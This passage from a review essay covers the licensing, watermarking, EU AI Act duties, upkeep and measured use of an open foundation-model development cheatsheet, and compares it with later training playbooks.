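The main objection is that criminals will ignore the terms while careful users struggle to interpret them. A company would have to work out, for example, whether a hiring tool breaks a rule against discrimination. The legal basis is also uncertain, because conventional software licences rely on copyright, and Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation argues in TechTarget's *A legal minefield* that model weights may not qualify for it.

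Longpre and colleagues see these licences more as a way to establish norms than as binding contracts, but they still advise developers to consider restrictions where misuse is a risk. That advice is reasonable if the team treats the licence as a public statement of acceptable use and does not rely on it to prevent harm.

A model with use restrictions cannot count as open source. The standard for that label became more specific in late 2024, after the Cheatsheet came out, when the Open Source Initiative finalised its Open Source AI Definition. It requires developers to provide enough information for others to understand how they built the model. They don't have to release training data they have no right to share, but they must describe it in detail. Critics of this compromise think a release without the training data is incomplete, because training data is to a model what source code is to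 a program.

Few prominent models meet even this standard. Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk surveyed 68 models in May 2026 and found that none of the 40 that were not closed qualified as open-source AI, according to TechTarget. Half of the 40 had openly licensed weights, and the other half had downloadable weights under more restrictive terms. The small team could be more open than all of them if it trained on openly licensed text and published its data and code.

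Developers who want a permissive licence usually choose Apache 2.0 or MIT, both written for software. OpenMDW is a newer alternative designed for models. The Linux Foundation launched it in 2025 and released version 1.1 on 28 May 2026, when the chipmaker NVIDIA said it would use the licence for four families of models (Linux Foundation, 2026). According to *The Open Source Legacy and AI's Licensing Challenge* (White, 2025), one OpenMDW file can cover weights, code, data and documentation. It grants rights under patent, database and trade secret law as well as copyright, and places no restrictions on a model's outputs. Users who pass the material on must keep the licence text and notices.

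The OpenMDW licence covers only what a developer chooses to release, so a model can use the licence without meeting the Open Source AI Definition. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (2026), published on the licence's own website, reported that 12 groups of publishers were using the licence for 48 groups of models.

In *For Approval*, Dolan (2026) submitted the licence to the Open Source Initiative on behalf of the Linux Foundation on 13 August 2026. Reviewers were still debating it at the end of the month. Dolan acknowledged that much of the debate concerned a clause that ends a user's rights if they sue over copyright in the model materials. A programmer who used an OpenMDW model and then sued because its developer had trained it on her code could lose the right to use it. Many open-source licences have a similar clause for patents, but extending it to copyright is contentious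 while authors and developers are fighting over training data.

Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that he saw no compelling reason to prefer OpenMDW to a standard licence such as Apache 2.0. Apache 2.0 is probably the safer choice for the small team's weights and code, since most companies' lawyers already know it. Whichever licence it picks, the team should list the licences of its datasets and any model it started from, because it cannot grant rights that belong to someone else.

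### Watermarks and monitoring

A watermark is a hidden pattern that helps people recognise a model's output. In a simple version for text, a secret key marks half the vocabulary as favoured before each word, and the program makes the model more likely to choose words from that half. A detector with the key then counts the favoured words. On average, 200 words of ordinary text would contain about 100, with a standard deviation of 7. A count of 140 would occur by chance in fewer than one in ten million ordinary texts. If someone rewrote half the passage, the count might drop to 120, which about 1 in 350 unmarked texts would reach. A detector set to catch the rewritten passage would therefore wrongly flag some people's own writing.

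Longpre and colleagues found no robust watermark for text and only limited ones for images. They also worry that too much trust in watermarks could lead to false accusations, and that people may have a right to write without being traced. Later results support much of this caution. In 2024, Jovanović and colleagues showed that for under $50, an attacker could learn to forge or remove several leading text watermarks with a success rate above 80%. The same year, Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that it had tested its SynthID watermark on nearly 20 million Gemini responses without a noticeable loss of quality. The test showed that watermarking is practical for a large service, but Google warns that heavy rewriting or translation weakens detection.

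The program that generates text usually adds the watermark, so a user who runs an open-weights model can switch that step off. The small team therefore has little to gain from watermarking.

Other kinds of monitoring are more useful to the team. It can require people to identify themselves before downloading the model, although copies may then circulate freely. It can also provide an address for reporting harm. Partnership on AI suggests reading public feedback on code repositories and forums, notifying partners of serious incidents, and considering whether to end support for a model that causes harm.

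### What EU law requires

Some of this advice is now law in the European Union. The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before that date. Models are partially exempt if they have a free and open-source licence and their weights, architecture and usage information are public. The Act imposes extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk.

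| Duty | Ordinary models | Exempt open-source models | Systemic-risk models, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to developers who build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | No | No | Yes |

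Licence choice therefore has legal consequences. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines deny the exemption to models licensed only for research or non-commercial use, and to models whose developers charge for them. According to White, the Linux Foundation intends OpenMDW to qualify.

These duties probably don't apply to the small team. Under the guidelines, a language model generally counts as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10²³ operations. The team's model would need 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations on the shorter training run and 2.7 × 10²² on the longer one, which is about a quarter of the threshold. A team that finetunes someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the finetuning uses more than a third of the original training compute, and then only for its own changes.

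Anyone who provides a finished AI system that generates text, images, audio or video has a separate duty to mark the output in a machine-readable way, as far as is technically feasible. The Act does not exempt open-source systems from this duty. A developer who turns the team's model into a public chatbot may therefore need to add a watermark or similar marking, even though the team had good reasons to release the model without one.

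## How the Cheatsheet has been kept up and used

The Cheatsheet's contents date from March 2024. The EU's duties for model providers and the OpenMDW licence both came later, so upkeep matters to anyone using the site today. How well the list has been kept up doesn't show whether developers have used it.

New entries, corrections to old ones and contributions from outside the original team would be good evidence that the Cheatsheet has been kept up. Use is harder to establish, because a citation or a GitHub star shows only that someone knew of the Cheatsheet. A model report or course that named it as the reason for a choice would be better evidence. A comparison between developers who had the list and similar developers who did not would be the best evidence.

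### Promises and errors on the site

EleutherAI announced the Cheatsheet as a "living resource" and promised to recognise people who contributed. Longpre and colleagues describe it on the home page as "actively maintained", a phrase that was still there in August 2025.

Ai2 has published two conflicting sets of instructions for adding entries through the site's code. In May 2026, its *Add to Cheatsheet* directed contributors to a single data file, whereas the instructions in its code repository in November 2025 pointed to a folder of content pages. At least one set is probably out of date, and volunteers can't easily tell which. Both still included the line "Citation coming soon", although the paper came out in 2024.

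Another mistake is in Ai2's *39 Pretraining Data Sources*, which opens with a paragraph recommending well-optimised codebases. That paragraph seems to belong on the page about training code. Someone choosing a dataset therefore sees 39 options without any introductory advice on how to choose. That advice, such as checking how the makers filtered a dataset, is on the home page.

Each of these errors would take a few minutes to fix, but they were still there in 2026, which suggests that nobody regularly reads through the site.

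### Entries that have gone out of date

The risk pages are a better test of whether the Cheatsheet has been kept up to date, because AI safety has changed so much since 2024. As of May 2026, all 26 entries in Ai2's *26 Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models* had first appeared in 2023 or earlier, 18 of them in 2023.

Four entries from this page and Ai2's *24 Risk & Harms Evaluation Resources for Foundation Models* show what has happened to some of the older material.

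| Entry, as listed in April or May 2026 | What has changed |
|---|---|
| Google's safety filters for its PaLM models, with 16 attributes | Google has retired PaLM in favour of Gemini |
| The beta of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy | OpenAI replaced it in April 2025 with a version that stopped tracking persuasion and added AI self-improvement |
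| An early version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, with four safety levels, the highest still speculative | Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024 and has revised it since |
| Meta's first Llama Guard, a filter for text | Meta had released three newer versions by April 2025, and the latest of them also checks images |

This sample deliberately focuses on companies' products and policies, which go out of date faster than most things on the list, so the proportion of outdated entries overall is probably much lower. A dataset such as RealToxicityPrompts, which has 100,000 snippets of web text, still works as it did when it was released, though newer models may have trained on it.

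The PaLM entry does little harm, because the Gemini filters are listed just above it. The outdated policies are a bigger problem. A startup might reasonably copy a large company's list of dangers when planning its own tests. If it copied the list in OpenAI's beta policy, it would have no category for a model that speeds up AI research, and it wouldn't learn from the entry that OpenAI had since added one.

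The site also lacks some material that is in the paper. Longpre and colleagues describe four safety tests there that neither risk page lists:

- HarmBench covers 18 methods of provoking harmful output, and its subjects include biological weapons, for which the site's evaluation page has no dedicated test.
- TrustLLM combines more than 30 existing datasets on truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics.
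- SafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese, which makes automatic grading easier.

A team planning its safety tests should therefore read the paper as well as the site.

In their summary of common practice, Longpre and colleagues criticise the field for "standalone, flashy, one-off projects" that people build for credit, and for neglecting datasets after release. Researchers likewise get credit for publishing a list of tools, but very little for checking its links two years later.

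### Who has contributed

The repository had six contributors in November 2025, by GitHub's count, and no packaged releases. A reader would have to search the code's change history to find out which entries are new. The authors advertised "250+" resources at launch, so the 279 entries counted in 2026 could reflect modest growth or none.

In May 2026, the contributors' page listed only the paper's 23 authors and the web developer, Justin Riddiough. Ai2 may have added outside suggestions from the submission form without naming the people who sent them, since acknowledgement is optional. But there is no public sign of the wider community of contributors hoped for in the launch announcement.

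Ai2 has meanwhile worked on another list, *Awesome Open (Source) Language Models* (2024), which began as a companion to a tutorial on opening up the process of building language models at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. It collects links related to OLMo, the institute's own open model, and its maintainers were still changing it in September 2025. The list is a plain page of links, so it is much simpler to maintain than the Cheatsheet's website, which has 21 categories and tags for each kind of data.

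### Signs of use

The Cheatsheet has drawn attention on GitHub, where its repository had 268 stars and 20 forks (copies that others make to modify) by July 2026, according to Riddiough's profile. The newer Ai2 list already had 345 stars and 29 forks several months earlier. EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness, one of the tools the Cheatsheet recommends, has more than 10,000 stars. The comparison with the Harness is a little unfair because developers need its code to run their tests, while readers of the Cheatsheet have no reason to visit GitHub.

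The paper's academic reception is also weak evidence of use. Reviewers for *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which published it, judge whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. Acceptance therefore doesn't show that developers found the paper useful. The Social Science Research Council, an American nonprofit, lists it in an online citation library, but that doesn't show that anyone followed its advice.

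A citation count is an imperfect measure of how much the Cheatsheet is used. It can include papers that cite the Cheatsheet only to support a passing remark that AI documentation is poor, along with papers that cite it because the researchers used it to choose their tools. Only the second kind is evidence of use. The count could also miss many users, because a student who found a deduplication tool through the site would normally cite the tool, and the site still gives no citation for itself.

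Hugging Face automatically lists, on a paper's page, the models and datasets whose descriptions link to the paper. In February 2026, the page for the paper by Longpre and colleagues showed no linked models, datasets, demonstrations or collections. This is a little more informative than a citation count, since many of the intended readers publish their models on Hugging Face. But the tally only includes links to the preprint, not links to the website or use of the tools found there.

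The clearest sign of the Cheatsheet's influence is a GitHub catalogue of language models with permissive licences, begun in 2024. Its developer named the Cheatsheet as one of two main inspirations, along with a directory of generative AI by Stella Biderman. The catalogue is meant as a quicker and narrower reference than either. It runs from GPT-1, released in 2018, to a Mistral model from 2025, and marks which developers also published their data or code. This is limited evidence of influence, since it shows only that the Cheatsheet helped inspire another useful list.

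The Common Pile is weak evidence that people use the Cheatsheet. Its makers did much of what the Cheatsheet advises, but five of them had helped to write the Cheatsheet, so they already knew the tools and would probably have worked this way anyway.

There is no good public evidence that the Cheatsheet has changed what a developer did. No known model report, course or official guideline credits it with a particular decision. It may still have influenced developers without being credited, because people seldom record how they first heard of a tool.

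### Whether lists of tools change practice

Research on similar resources gives some reasons for doubt. None of the following three studies examined the Cheatsheet.

*Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2023) examined how 27 AI ethics toolkits describe ethical problems, who is meant to do the work and what help the toolkits provide. It found a mismatch between the work they call for and the support they give, with little guidance on power within organisations in particular. The Cheatsheet seems open to the same criticism. Its advice to start documentation early is good, but an engineer whose manager wants to skip documentation needs a different kind of help. This gap matters less for a three-person academic team than for a startup with investors and a launch date.

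Ojewale and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems and catalogued 390 audit tools. Many of the tools help to set standards or evaluate systems, but they fell short on two other things auditors needed, discovering harms and getting someone to act on the results. The Cheatsheet is similarly uneven, with 75 of its 279 entries on evaluation and harm taxonomies and nine on monitoring how people use a released model. Its authors complain that monitoring tools are weak, so the imbalance probably reflects what was available to list.

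The third study, *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024), is the most relevant to use. It reviewed 37 publications that discuss evaluations of such tools. Most of these evaluations focused much more on whether people found a tool usable than on whether it changed how they built AI. The lack of evidence about the Cheatsheet is therefore typical of the field.

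A direct test of the Cheatsheet would be fairly easy to run. The organisers of a model-building course could give it to half of the teams, chosen at random, and let the others search as they normally would. They could then count how many teams in each group checked their dataset licences, removed test questions from their training data and published working evaluation scripts. The teams without the Cheatsheet might do quite well, because AI assistants can now find and compare tools on request. Even then, the maintainers would learn whether a hand-picked list still saves anyone time.

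In their discussion, Longpre and colleagues call the tools "a starting point, but not in themselves sufficient for responsible development", because the tools mostly concern the model and developers must also study how people will use the finished product. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the Cheatsheet leaves things out, but it doesn't answer the complaint about upkeep. The Cheatsheet is intended for newcomers, who are the least able to tell which entries are out of date.

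### Later training guides

Newcomers also have more guides to choose from than they did in 2024. Hugging Face, where three of the Cheatsheet's authors worked, has since published two long ones that take a different approach.

*The Ultra-Scale Playbook* (2025) explains how to train a model across many GPUs. It covers the main ways of dividing the work, such as giving each GPU different data or splitting the model, and shows how each affects memory and speed. The team ran more than 4,000 experiments on up to 512 GPUs to support its advice. On the same topic, the Cheatsheet mostly directs readers to code and other people's tutorials.

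*The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is closer to what a small team needs. It follows the training of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 11 trillion tokens, and begins with the question of whether the reader should train a model at all. It also describes how, about 1 trillion tokens into the run, the developers found that the model was doing worse than expected, traced the problem to a mistake in how they had set random seeds across GPUs, and started again. Lessons like this will remain useful after the model is obsolete, and a list of repositories can't teach them.

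For someone about to start a training run, either playbook is more useful than the Cheatsheet's training pages. Both give measurements and reasons for choosing one method over another, while the Cheatsheet has a sentence or two on each tool. But the playbooks are mainly about making training work, mostly for text. They offer much less on tracing data licences, choosing a harm taxonomy, licensing a model or handling speech data. A developer with those questions would still do better to start with the Cheatsheet, then look for newer versions of what it lists.
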